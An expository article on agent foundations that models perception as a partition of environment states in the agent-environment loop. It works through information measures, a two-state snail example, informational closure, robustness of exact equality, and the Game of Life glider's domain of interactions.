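# Perception as a partition of the environment, and how it depends on the coupling between agent and environment

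## Partitions, information and the loop between agent and environment

Agent foundations is the largely mathematical study of what it takes for part of the world to count as an agent, meaning something that perceives, acts and pursues goals. In one approach, an agent perceives a difference between two states of its environment if the difference changes what happens to the agent. Otherwise, the two states are the same state for that agent.

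Burnt toast and a burning curtain can fill a kitchen smoke alarm's chamber with the same smoke. The alarm then sounds the same way, so the two situations belong to one class for the alarm. Clean air and a gas leak without smoke belong to another class, because the alarm stays silent in both. Sorting all the states of the kitchen this way gives a set of classes that shows exactly which differences in the kitchen affect the alarm.

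### Partitions

A relation between the members of a set is an equivalence relation if every member bears it to itself, if it always holds in both directions, and if a bears it to c whenever a bears it to b and b bears it to c. "Has the same effect as" meets all three conditions because it rests on an equality. "Is hard to tell from" fails the third, since a person may feel no difference between weights of 100 and 101 grams, or between 101 and 102, and so on up the scale, but still feel the difference between 100 and 150. Formal accounts avoid this problem by comparing exact probabilities. If the person answers "heavier" even slightly more often for one weight than for another, the two weights have different effects and belong in different classes. A tiny difference in probability therefore separates two states as completely as a large one.

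An equivalence relation partitions its set into non-empty subsets, called cells, that do not overlap and together cover the whole set. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls them blocks. If the kitchen has only the four states above, the smoke alarm's partition has two cells, one containing clean air and leaking gas, the other containing burnt toast and the burning curtain. The partition for an alarm with a dead battery has a single cell containing all four states. At the other extreme, each state has its own cell. Four states allow 15 possible partitions, and ten states allow 115,975.

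One partition refines another when each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. The first is then called finer and the second coarser. In many pairs, neither partition refines the other. For example, a gas alarm in the same kitchen puts leaking gas in one cell and the remaining three states in a second. Neither alarm's partition refines the other's, because the gas alarm groups clean air with burnt toast, which the smoke alarm separates, and the smoke alarm groups clean air with leaking gas, which the gas alarm separates.

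A householder who hears both alarms can distinguish more situations than with either alarm alone. The householder's partition consists of the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one alarm's partition and a cell of the other's. It has three cells: clean air, leaking gas, and toast and curtain together, since neither alarm separates those two. This is the coarsest common refinement of the two alarms' partitions, meaning that it refines both, and every other partition that refines both also refines it.

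### Information

A partition shows which distinctions exist, but it does not show how far they narrow things down. That takes probabilities. The entropy of a variable X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all values x. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. Suppose an agent's partition sorts the eight into cells of 4, 2 and 2. The cells have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and their entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The other 1.5 bits are lost on the agent. Half the time the state lies in the large cell, where 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and half the time it lies in one of the small cells, where 1 bit remains.

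Mutual information puts this in general form. It is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If X is the state and Y is the cell, the mutual information is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

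These figures depend on how often each state occurs, while the partition itself does not. If the large cell had a probability of 98 percent and each small cell 1 percent, the same partition would carry only about 0.16 bits. Similarly, a smoke alarm conveys very little information on average because the air is nearly always clean, yet the distinction between smoke and clean air is important. Bits measure how much a distinction reduces uncertainty, which is separate from its value to the agent.

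Conditional mutual information is what one variable tells about another beyond what a third already tells:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

Knowing whether the state lies in the cell of four gives 1 of the 1.5 bits, and learning the exact cell adds the remaining 0.5.

Conditioning can also raise the mutual information, and for agents this is often the more interesting case. For example, suppose a lamp has a push-button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and someone presses the button half the time, regardless of the lamp's state. The lamp's final state alone gives no information about whether the button was pressed, so the mutual information between the two is zero. Once the initial state is also known, the final state determines whether the button was pressed, and the conditional mutual information is one bit. A calculation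 that left out the initial state would therefore show no effect of the button.

### The perception-action loop

The lamp changes in steps, as do most of the systems in this literature. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, gave the basic vocabulary in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A state is any condition of a system "that can be recognised if it occurs again", and in a determinate machine each state has exactly one successor. A Markov chain is the probabilistic version, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

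The perception-action loop divides such a chain into two interacting parts. In the form that Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, start from, one part is the agent's memory M and the other is the environment E. "Memory" here covers the whole state of the agent, as far as the model represents it. On paper the loop is two rows of points, M above and E below, with one column for each time step. Two arrows leave each M, one to the next M and one down to the next E. Two arrows leave each E in the same way, one to the next E and one up to the next M. No arrow joins the two points of a single column, so neither part affects the other instantly. With a prime for the next time step, the drawing amounts to the equation

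p(m′, e′ | m, e) = p(m′ | m, e) · p(e′ | m, e).

The first factor contains all of the environment's influence on the agent, and the second contains all of the agent's influence on the environment. M and E together form a Markov chain. M alone usually does not, because the agent's earlier states can contain information about the environment that its present state has lost, and this information can help predict what will happen to the agent next.

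This bare loop has no separate sensors or actions. Biehl and Polani recover the sensor values by grouping together environment states that influence the agent's next state in the same way, and they recover the actions by grouping agent states correspondingly. Other versions include sensors and actions from the start. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), the environment produces a sensor value, which feeds the memory. The memory gives rise to an action, which helps to produce the next environment state, and that state yields a new sensor value. The next memory state depends on the new sensor value, the old memory and the action just performed. The action has to be included separately because, when the agent chooses at random, the old memory does not determine which action it took. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) compares its own model with four earlier ones and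 finds that they differ mainly in how they treat the agent's dynamics. Its model describes the agent with a single table of transition probabilities, while the earlier ones need two.

An agent and its environment are coupled when each influences the other. William Warren's *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006) treats them as coupled both mechanically and informationally. When a person bounces a ball on a racquet, for example, the racquet moves the ball, and the player uses information about the ball to guide the racquet. Coupling also determines which states of agent and environment occur together. A player who keeps a steady rhythm never encounters most of the positions the ball could take.

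*Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2004) describes a simulated agent that moved one cell per step on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre. Its only sensor pointed to the neighbouring cell with the strongest signal. The researchers started the agent at random in a square around the source and used simulated evolution to find controllers that maximised the mutual information between their final memory state and the starting cell. In one version the square had 121 cells, or 6.9 bits, while the largest controllers they mapped had eight memory states, which can hold 3 bits at most, so each final state had to stand for many starting cells. The evolved controllers sorted the cells almost cleanly into classes, in some cases separating odd cells from even ones, as on a chessboard, or the northern half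 of the square from the southern half.

In a smaller version of the task, Klyubin and colleagues compared controllers that had to follow the signal with controllers that could move in any way. The unconstrained controllers captured clearly more information about where they had started. Both kinds had the same sensor, so the gain came from how they moved. What an agent can distinguish over time therefore depends on its movement as well as its sensors.

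Biehl traces the loop back at least to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who wrote around 1920 about the Umwelt, the world as it exists for a given animal. Ashby's books of the 1950s treated organisms as machines interacting with their surroundings, and his 1956 book has sections on coupling and feedback and a chapter on the "quantity of variety". Randall Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. Information-theoretic treatments of the loop came in the 2000s. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had already described control as a flow of information from a system into its controller and back, but Klyubin and colleagues found that such work did not directly address how actions, through the environment, change what the sensors receive later.

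### A thin sense of perception

Biehl and Polani, following Beer, define perception as all effects that the environment has on an agent. This definition does not imply that the agent has experiences. It also does not require any part of the system to serve as a sense organ, since a perception is just a class of environment states.

The definition is arguably too broad. It implies that a stone warmed by the sun perceives the sun, and that a blow to the head is as much a perception as the sight of the fist. Biehl answers that an agent must also act and pursue goals, so the stone can perceive without being an agent. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the thesis does not define the pursuit of goals. Richer definitions, which require a perceiver to infer something about the outside world, would rule out the stone's perception itself. But they would also assume much about perception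 that one might prefer to discover. The thinner definition has the advantage that one can compute perception for any system whose transition probabilities are known.

### Four choices

Even in the thin sense, no environment has a single correct partition for "the agent". Every account depends on four choices, stated or not, and each can change the result.

One is what counts as the agent. *Ashby's experimental method in design* (2017) quotes a passage about a swinging pendulum from Ashby's *Design for a Brain*. The pendulum has endless properties, including the bacteria on its bob, so the experimenter has to select a few variables, and in doing so "he defines the system". The same applies to agents. Suppose a robot's microphone registers a hum that its controller ignores. Hum and silence are in the same cell of the partition if the agent is the controller alone, but in different cells if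 the agent includes the microphone. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* counts even a robot's physical sensors and actuators as part of the environment. Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, argues that the proper unit for explaining behaviour is the brain, body and environment together, but describing what the agent perceives still requires a boundary between agent and environment.

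The partition also depends on what counts as an effect on the agent. An effect could be any change in the probabilities of the agent's next state, or only a change that bears on something in particular, such as its survival. It also matters whether we consider all the agent's possible states or only its current one. For example, a whisper and silence may have the same effect on a sleeping dog but different effects on a dog that is awake.

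The number of time steps matters as well. A cigarette that has just begun to smoulder behind the sofa makes no difference to a smoke alarm in the next second, but it may in ten minutes. Biehl shows that looking further ahead can only make the partition finer. The one-step probabilities are sums of the two-step ones,

p(m′ | m, e) = Σ p(m′, m″ | m, e),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible states m″ two steps ahead. Two environment states that agree on every two-step probability must therefore agree on the one-step probabilities too. A longer view may split a cell, but it never merges two.

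Finally, the partition depends on which environment states are being sorted. In the perception-action loop, the modeller supplies p(m′ | m, e) for every pair of agent and environment states, including pairs that the coupling never brings about. For a pattern inside a larger simulated world, the corresponding probability is a ratio whose denominator is the probability that the pattern's history and the given surroundings occur together. The ratio is undefined when that probability is zero, so Biehl classifies only surroundings that can occur together with the pattern. For a given agent state, leaving out environment states can shrink or remove a cell, but it cannot put two states that had different effects into the same cell.

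## A two-state agent in a three-state environment

An invented snail and its surroundings have few enough states for a complete calculation. The snail is either in its shell (state 0) or out of it (state 1), and its surroundings have three states. Each hour, the snail's next state depends, with some randomness, on its present state and on the surroundings. The table gives the probability that the snail will be out in the next hour, and one minus this number is the probability that it will be in its shell.

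| Surroundings (e) | Snail in its shell (m = 0) | Snail out (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: rain, food nearby | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2: rain, no food | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3: dry, no food | 0.1 | 0.2 |

### The sensor partition

Biehl and Polani put two environment states e and ê in the same cell when

p(m′ | m, e) = p(m′ | m, ê) for every m and every m′.

Here m runs over the agent's present states and m′ over its next states. The result is called the sensor partition, and each of its cells is one possible sensor value, or perception.

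The sensor partition can be computed from a table with one row for each environment state. Each row lists the probabilities of the agent's next states from each of its present states, and environment states with equal rows belong to the same cell. The snail's three rows are (0.9, 0.5), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2). No two are equal, so the partition has three cells with one state in each. If the snail ignored its surroundings, all three rows would be equal and the partition would have a single cell.

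A state-specific partition uses only one column of the table. For the snail in its shell, the cells are {1, 2} and {3}, because rain brings it out equally often with or without food. For the snail outside, they are {1} and {2, 3}, because food makes it more likely to stay out, but without food, rain makes no difference. The sensor partition is the coarsest common refinement of these two partitions. It separates all three states, even though the snail never responds differently to all three in a single hour.

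Biehl's thesis gives a general version of this case, with a fixed agent state and probabilities q, r and s for the three environment states. If all three probabilities are equal, there is one cell, which Biehl counts as no perception. If q equals r but not s, there are two perceptions, as for the snail in its shell. If all three differ, the agent's response distinguishes every state of the environment. Biehl fixes the agent's state because he is working towards a definition for patterns with no fixed place, whose past is already settled.

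Biehl and Polani reach the same state-specific condition in their joint paper and describe it as the relation that defines the sensor partition. Strictly, the two relations differ, because the sensor partition requires equality for every agent state and the state-specific partition requires it for only one. The snail's partitions show that the resulting partitions can differ too.

Grouping states by their effects is an older idea. Biehl and Polani point to Balduzzi's *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011), which used it to describe cellular automata at coarser scales. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares that all change by the same local rule. Balduzzi combined several squares into a unit and then merged some of the unit's states. He merged two states b and b′ if they had the same effects on the other units, whatever the rest of the system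 was doing, and also arose with the same probabilities, p(b | c) = p(b′ | c) for every input c. The second condition can separate states that have identical effects, so his grouping is at least as fine as one based on effects alone.

Balduzzi tried the method on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose squares are either on or off. He grouped the 512 states of a three-by-three patch by their effect on another patch at various distances, allowing more time steps for longer distances. The number of classes fell exponentially with distance and settled at five. Four of them were the phases of the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The fifth contained all the states that had no effect on the distant patch, which were equivalent to an empty patch. The states a distant patch can distinguish therefore depend on which effects reach it as well as on how it responds.

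### Why no influence is missing

Grouping environment states discards detail but preserves the environment's influence on the agent. Biehl and Polani state this as a theorem, which Biehl proves in full in his thesis. The theorem compares two versions of the perception-action loop. In the bare loop, an arrow runs directly from the environment E to the agent's next state M′. The extended loop replaces this arrow with a route through a sensor variable S, whose values are the cells of the sensor partition. It also routes the agent's influence on the environment through an action variable A, whose values come from grouping agent states that have the same effect on the environment's next state, whatever state the environment is in. If the snail's surroundings changed in the same way whether it was in or out, it would have only one action in this sense.

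The theorem states that the extension leaves the probability of every joint history of agent and environment unchanged. The proof has three steps.

1. Define p(m′ | m, s) as p(m′ | m, e) for any environment state e in the cell s. The choice of e does not matter, because all the states in a cell give the same probabilities.
2. To find the probability of a history of M and E in the extended loop, add up the probabilities of all the histories of sensor values and actions that could accompany it. Only one of these is possible, because E determines S and M determines A. The sum therefore has a single term.
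3. In that term, replace each sensor value with the environment state that produced it, and each action with the agent state that produced it. The result is the product of transition probabilities from the bare loop.

In the extended loop, the environment can affect the agent only through S. If the grouping had lost an influence that matters to the process, at least one history would have a different probability.

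The theorem alone shows only that the cells of the sensor partition are fine enough. It would also hold if S were the complete environment state or any other partition that refines the sensor partition. The cells are no finer than necessary because of how the sensor partition is defined. Merging two cells would give a single sensor value to environment states that affect the agent differently in at least one of its own states. This would alter the joint process, provided that those agent and environment states occur together. If they never do, the difference does not appear in the process.

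### How much a distinction carries

Suppose the three kinds of surroundings are equally likely, whichever state the snail is in. Each of its state-specific partitions then has one cell with probability ⅔ and another with probability ⅓, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits in both cases. But the snail's next state does not carry equal amounts of information about the surroundings. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. For the snail in its shell, the average probability of being out next is 0.633, and

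I(M′; E | M = 0) = h(0.633) − h(0.9) = 0.9481 − 0.4690 = 0.479 bits.

For the snail outside, the average probability is 0.3, and

I(M′; E | M = 1) = h(0.3) − [h(0.5) + 2h(0.2)]/3 = 0.8813 − 0.8146 = 0.067 bits.

In each line, the second term is the average uncertainty that remains once the surroundings are known.

The difference also appears in how well an observer can guess the state of the environment from what the snail does. An observer who sees whether a snail in its shell comes out can guess correctly 90 percent of the time whether it is raining, compared with 67 percent for always guessing rain. An observer who sees whether a snail outside its shell stays out can guess correctly 70 percent of the time whether there is food, hardly better than the 67 percent for always guessing that there is none.

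The gap between entropy and information can be far larger. If the probabilities for the snail outside were 0.201, 0.2 and 0.2, its partition would still be {1} and {2, 3}, with the same entropy of 0.918 bits, but its next state would carry only about a millionth of a bit of information about the surroundings.

Partition and information are nevertheless connected. All the information about the environment that arrives in a step passes through the sensor value. Since S is a function of E, the chain rule for mutual information gives

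I(M′; E | M) = I(M′; S | M) + I(M′; E | M, S).

The last term is zero, because once the agent's state and the cell are known, the exact environment state makes no further difference to the probabilities for M′. Hence

I(M′; E | M) = I(M′; S | M) = H(S | M) − H(S | M, M′) ≤ H(S | M).

The entropy of the sensor value is an upper limit on the information the agent receives, and the agent's number of states sets another. A snail with two states can take in at most 1 bit per hour, however many cells its sensor partition has.

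If new surroundings arise at random each hour, independently of what came before, the snail spends 52.5 percent of its time in its shell in the long run. It receives an average of 0.525 × 0.479 + 0.475 × 0.067 = 0.283 bits per hour. H(S | M) is 1.585 bits, so the snail takes in less than a fifth of what its sensor partition allows.

### Looking further ahead

These figures cover a single step. Over two steps, the comparison uses the probabilities of whole paths. Biehl shows that this can split cells but never merge them.

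A snail that starts in its shell can distinguish more states if the surroundings stay the same for two hours. In the rain, it comes out with probability 0.9, with or without food. Once outside, it stays out for the second hour with probability 0.5 if there is food and 0.2 if there is not. The probability of being out in both hours is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with food and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 without. Because these probabilities differ, the cell {1, 2} splits, and the two-step partition separates all three states. The information rises from 0.479 to 0.648 bits.

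The same happens to a snail that starts outside. Without food, it withdraws with probability 0.8 in either kind of weather. It then comes out again with probability 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is dry, which splits the cell {2, 3}. In both cases, the new distinction appears because the snail moves into a state where it responds to something it ignored before.

A longer horizon does not always refine the partition. If the surroundings changed at random every hour, the second hour would reveal nothing more about the first hour's surroundings, and the partition would stay the same. Using probabilities over the whole path also matters. Biehl notes that one can build a partition from any selection of future times, but leaving out the next step removes the guarantee of refinement. Suppose an agent goes to one of two states depending on its environment, and then always returns to where it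 began. A partition based only on its state after two steps would have a single cell, even though the environment affected its state after the first step.

### Informational closure

The information I(M′; E | M) also describes how an agent and its environment are related. In 2006, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues called a system informationally closed when this quantity is zero. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains that, loosely, we can describe a closed system without referring to its environment. The snail is not closed, because it gets new information about its surroundings each hour.

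Closure is trivial when agent and environment are independent. In the non-trivial form, the agent's next state is correlated with the environment, so I(M′; E) is above zero, but the agent's present state already contains all the information that the next state carries about the environment. For example, take an environment that alternates between day and night, and an agent that switches between two states at every step, as a simple timer might. If the two start synchronized, the agent's next state reveals whether it is day or night now, so I(M′; E) is 1 bit. The agent's present state also reveals this, so I(M′; E | M) is zero.

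Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, propose non-trivial closure as the mark of conscious processes. They also draw attention to a point that Bertschinger's group had already made about causes, that an agent can achieve non-trivial closure either by modelling the environment, as the timer does in a minimal way, or by passively copying it. Suppose the copier's next state is always the environment's present state. The copier's present state is then the environment's previous state, and because day always follows night, that is enough to predict the copier's next state. The copier therefore has the same figures as the timer, 1 bit and zero.

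The timer and the copier have different sensor partitions. The timer's has one cell, because day and night affect it in the same way, and the copier's has two. If one night lasted twice as long as usual, the copier would follow the change but the timer would not. This never happens in the regular cycle, so the information measures have the same values for both agents.

The agent is closed, meaning I(M′; E | M) is zero, if and only if, for each agent state that occurs, all the environment states that occur with it lie in one cell of that state's partition. The copier's night state occurs only with day, so in that state the copier never has two environment states to distinguish. Closure thus depends on the coupling, while the sensor partition depends only on how the agent would respond. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point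 about causes, stating that closure "does not require causal independence".

Krakauer and colleagues also show that once a closed system's present state is known, its past states don't help predict what it will do next. The same can be true of a system that isn't closed. If the snail's surroundings change at random every hour, its past states don't help with the prediction either, even though it still receives new information from outside.

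Both groups measure non-trivial closure by a difference:

I(M′; E) − I(M′; E | M).

The timer and the copier both score 1 bit, but the score can also be negative. The push-button lamp, with the button as its environment, scores −1 because the two terms are 0 and 1 bit. This case also contradicts the claim by Chang and colleagues that I(M′; E) = 0 entails closure. Their claim is true if the system and its environment are entirely independent, but not in general. Krakauer and colleagues allow for such cases, in which neither the system nor the environment alone predicts much but the two together do.

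A high score does not establish closure either. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, studied a process that counts the outcomes of a random source. Given initial beliefs, a Bayesian statistician needs only this tally to estimate the source's probabilities. The score here is the information in the tally about all past outcomes minus the new information from the latest one. For a fair coin, each toss brings 1 bit of new information, while the entropy of the tally keeps growing. After 100 tosses it is about 4.4 bits, which gives a score of about 3.4. The score has no upper limit, yet the process never becomes closed, because even a perfect estimate of a coin's bias does not predict the next toss. To tell whether an agent is closed, one has to check I(M′; E | M) itself.

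### Exact and approximate equality

Sensor partitions depend on probabilities being exactly equal, which seems too fragile a basis for an account of perception. Two probabilities can both be 0.9 in an invented example, but a naturalist watching a real snail would have only estimates, perhaps 0.90 and 0.89. A partition based on such estimates would put nearly every environment state in its own cell.

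One reply is to keep the partition exact and use the information to measure how little a tiny difference matters. The difference between 0.2 and 0.201 amounted to only about a millionth of a bit. This works well for a single step, but small differences can add up if the environment stays the same for a long time. A coin that lands on tails with probability 0.51 is hard to tell from a fair one after ten tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the expected number of tails is 5,100 instead of 5,000, a gap of two standard deviations.

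Computer scientists who check the reliability of probabilistic systems have a similar problem with bisimilarity, a way of grouping the states of a Markov chain in which each state has a visible label. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. This condition applies again after every move, so bisimilar states behave alike indefinitely, whereas the sensor partition is based on only one step. Because bisimilarity also requires exact equality, researchers have developed a graded alternative, the bisimilarity distance. If the chain is run from both states side by side, with the random moves matched to keep the two runs as similar as possible, the distance is the probability that the runs will show different labels at some point. It is zero for bisimilar states and at most 1.

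Even this distance can jump when a probability changes slightly. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples with coins. If one person tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails, and another does the same with a coin whose chance of tails is higher by ε, the distance between the two is at most 2ε, so a small bias has a small effect. But suppose the first coin can never land on tails and the second does so with probability ε, and each is again tossed until tails comes up. The distance is 0 if ε is 0, but 1 if ε is positive, because the second coin will then eventually land on tails. The distance between two fair coins tossed for ever also jumps from 0 to 1 if one of them becomes even slightly biased.

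The harmless case is harmless because both processes end in the same state, after which nothing can separate them. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) proved that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under every sufficiently small change in the probabilities if and only if the two processes can be matched so that they are certain to meet in the same state. The paper also covers states that are not bisimilar and gives an efficient algorithm for finding which distances are stable. The algorithm makes it possible to check whether merging two states is safe in a model with estimated probabilities, though in some models it will not be.

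A more direct remedy would be to group environment states whose probabilities are nearly equal. But "is nearly equal to", like "is hard to tell from", is not an equivalence relation, so it gives no well-defined cells. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds the same defect in a measure of similarity from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most known approximate groupings share it, although at least one does give well-defined cells with a limited loss of reward. A simple way to get such cells is to round all probabilities to the nearest tenth and group states whose rounded values are equal. Small differences still matter at the boundaries between rounded values, so 0.249 and 0.251 fall into different cells, while 0.251 and 0.349 share one.

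Approximate grouping also needs some standard for how much error is acceptable. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) measures the error by lost reward. It groups states if their rewards, and their probabilities of moving into each group, differ by at most ε. An agent that plans with the groups instead of the original states then loses at most

[2ε + 2γε(n − 1)] / (1 − γ)³,

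where n is the number of original states and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. With three states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 56. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, however, the total weighted reward cannot exceed 10, so in this case the limit guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller, and a smaller ε or γ gives a useful guarantee. But the standard also requires a reward, and the snail's table does not include one.

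The objection is weaker when the equality has a structural cause. If the snail's shell keeps out the smell of food, food cannot affect a snail inside it within the hour. That is why the two probabilities of 0.9 are equal, and they would stay equal if a colder night lowered both to 0.7. If the smell does get in and the two numbers just happen to agree, almost any change in conditions would make them differ. The table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the snail works.

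## The glider in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, one rule governs every square of the grid, including the squares that make up the agent. The rule alone determines how the agent responds to any surroundings, so nobody has to invent a table of responses. Most surroundings destroy the agent, a possibility that the snail's table did not include.

### The rule and the pattern

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner popularized it in *Scientific American*. Each square of the grid has eight neighbours, including diagonal ones, and all the squares update at once. An ON square stays ON if two or three of its neighbours are ON, and otherwise turns OFF. An OFF square turns ON if exactly three of its neighbours are ON, and otherwise stays OFF (Futility Closet, *Friendly Fire*, 2018).

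In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) defines a glider as a non-empty three-by-three pattern that reappears after four steps, shifted one square horizontally and one vertically. He checked all 512 three-by-three patterns and found 16 that qualify. They are rotations and mirror images of two forms, which he calls the wedge (W) and the rocket (R). A glider in an empty grid alternates between these two forms.

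```
   W            R

 . X .        X . X
 . . X        . X X
 X X X        . X .
```

The five ON squares of a glider would turn into something else if many other ON squares were next to them. Beer therefore counts the 17 squares that neighbour the five as part of the glider too, for a total of 22, and requires those 17 to be OFF. The OFF squares act as a boundary, since no square outside the 22 touches an ON square of the glider.

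The glider moves, so the squares that belong to it change from step to step. In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl points out that no fixed division of the grid into agent and environment can describe it. His probabilistic treatment of patterns is meant to overcome this difficulty. Beer solves it by describing the environment relative to the glider. Wherever the glider is, it occupies 22 squares, and the ring of 24 squares around them is its immediate environment.

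### Maturana and Varela's terms

Beer took his vocabulary from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory of life starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system, such as a bacterium, is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to keep itself going. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Beer (2004) had already proposed reading the glider in these terms. Its squares are the components, and the processes are the applications of the rule that regenerate the pattern.

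Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, its actual components at a given moment. A glider changes its structure at every step, from one of the 16 configurations to another, but keeps its organisation as long as it remains a glider. A perturbation is an outside influence that can change the structure. It is destructive if the organisation does not survive it.

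The cognitive domain of a system is the set of all interactions it can take part in without losing its identity. Structural coupling is the continuing process in which a surviving system and its environment change each other, so that each selects which of the other's possible changes happen.

Calling this domain "cognitive" stretches the word's usual meaning. A glider does not learn or remember in any ordinary sense, and it has no aims. Beer acknowledges that the usage is controversial and offers "domain of interactions" as a neutral name. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, an honours thesis from Beer's group, Gaul (2025) writes that critics may keep a stricter sense of "cognition" provided they recognise a link between what a system can do and what it distinguishes. He traces this link from single cells to people.

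Gaul's comparison with the block shows how little the definition requires. A block is a two-by-two group of ON squares that never changes in an empty grid. It has only one configuration, so all the surroundings it survives have the same effect on it. Under the definition, it still has a cognitive domain, with one class in it. Applying the word "cognition" to something with only one possible response loses most of what people use the word for. The objection is therefore right about the word, but it doesn't affect the analysis of the glider, because none of Beer's counts depends on what they are called.

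### Every setting of the ring

The 24 squares of the ring have 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible settings. Beer tried them all around one W and one R, with the rest of the grid empty, and applied the rule once each time. The results for the other 14 configurations follow by rotation and reflection.

A W glider survives 72,440 settings, or 0.43 percent of the total, and an R glider survives 22,496, or 0.13 percent. Beer put two survivable settings in the same class if both turn a given configuration into the same next one. He found six classes and named them by colour.

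| Class | Form before | Form after | Direction of travel | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | W | R | unchanged | 8,320 |
| Brown | W | R | reversed | 8,192 |
| Blue | W | W | unchanged | 21,112 |
| Orange | W | R | reversed | 34,816 |
| Grey | R | W | unchanged | 15,456 |
| Green | R | R | turned by a right angle | 7,040 |

Black and grey are the null classes. Each contains the empty ring and every other setting that has the same effect on the glider. A W glider can meet any of 8,319 arrangements of ON squares and move on exactly as it would through empty space. A blue setting makes the glider skip its R phase. Brown and orange settings both send it back the way it came, but leave it in different configurations.

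At least one form survives in 93,788 settings, and the other 16,683,428 destroy both. The totals for W and R add up to more than 93,788 because 1,148 settings appear twice, as black for a W glider and as grey for an R glider. Each of the other survivable settings lets one form survive and destroys the other, so the effect of a setting also depends on the glider. For example, a blue setting turns a W glider into another W but destroys an R.

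Beer describes the six classes as the glider's Umwelt. They do not match anything a human observer would pick out, such as food or terrain, and two settings in the same class may have almost no ON squares in common. The six classes come from two state-specific partitions. One divides the settings that a W survives into four classes, and the other divides the settings that an R survives into two. The six do not form a single partition because the black and grey classes overlap.

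### Deriving the brown class

Trying every setting shows which ones belong together, but not why. Beer also derived each class from the rule by counting neighbours. The brown class is a manageable example. The drawing shows a W glider travelling down and to the right. X marks its ON squares, o marks its OFF squares, and numbers mark the ring.

```
  .   8   9  10  11  12   .
  .   7   o   o   o  13  14
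  5   6   o   X   o   o  15
  4   o   o   o   X   o  16
  3   o   X   X   X   o  17
  2   o   o   o   o   o  18
  1  24  23  22  21  20  19
```

A brown setting turns this glider into an R that moves up and to the left. Its ON squares form the pattern below. The top square of the pattern is the X on the fourth line of the drawing.

```
 . X .
 X X .
 X . X
```

The three upper ON squares of the new glider are already ON and stay ON whatever the ring contains. The conditions on the ring therefore come from the new glider's remaining squares.

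1. The square just above the left end of the bottom row of Xs has three ON neighbours inside the glider. In empty space it would turn ON, but in the new pattern it has to stay OFF. It needs a fourth ON neighbour, and the only ring square it touches is 6, so 6 must be ON.
2. The square to the right of the top X has two ON neighbours and also touches 13. It has to stay OFF, so 13 must be OFF.
3. The square below the middle of the bottom row has three ON neighbours and has to turn ON, so 21, 22 and 23 must all be OFF. The squares on either side of it have two ON neighbours each and have to stay OFF. This requires 20 and 24 to be OFF as well.
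4. The bottom right square of the glider has one ON neighbour and has to turn ON. Exactly two of the squares 17, 18 and 19 must therefore be ON.
5. Three OFF squares on the glider's right edge have to stay OFF. From bottom to top, this gives the conditions 2 + e₁₆ + e₁₇ + e₁₈ ≠ 3, 2 + e₁₅ + e₁₆ + e₁₇ ≠ 3 and 1 + e₁₄ + e₁₅ + e₁₆ ≠ 3, where e is 1 for an ON square and 0 for an OFF square.
6. Square 17 becomes an OFF square of the new glider. If 16, 17 and 18 were all ON, 17 would have two ON neighbours and stay ON, so they must not all be ON.

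The fourth condition leaves three cases. If 17 and 18 are ON, then 16 must be OFF, 15 ON and 14 OFF. If 17 and 19 are ON, then 16 must be ON, and 14 and 15 must be either both ON or both OFF. If 18 and 19 are ON, then 14, 15 and 16 must all be ON. This gives four possible patterns for squares 14 to 19.

The other 11 squares, 1 to 5 and 7 to 12, do not touch any part of what will be the new glider, so they can take any values. The class therefore has 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 members, the number Beer found by trying every setting.

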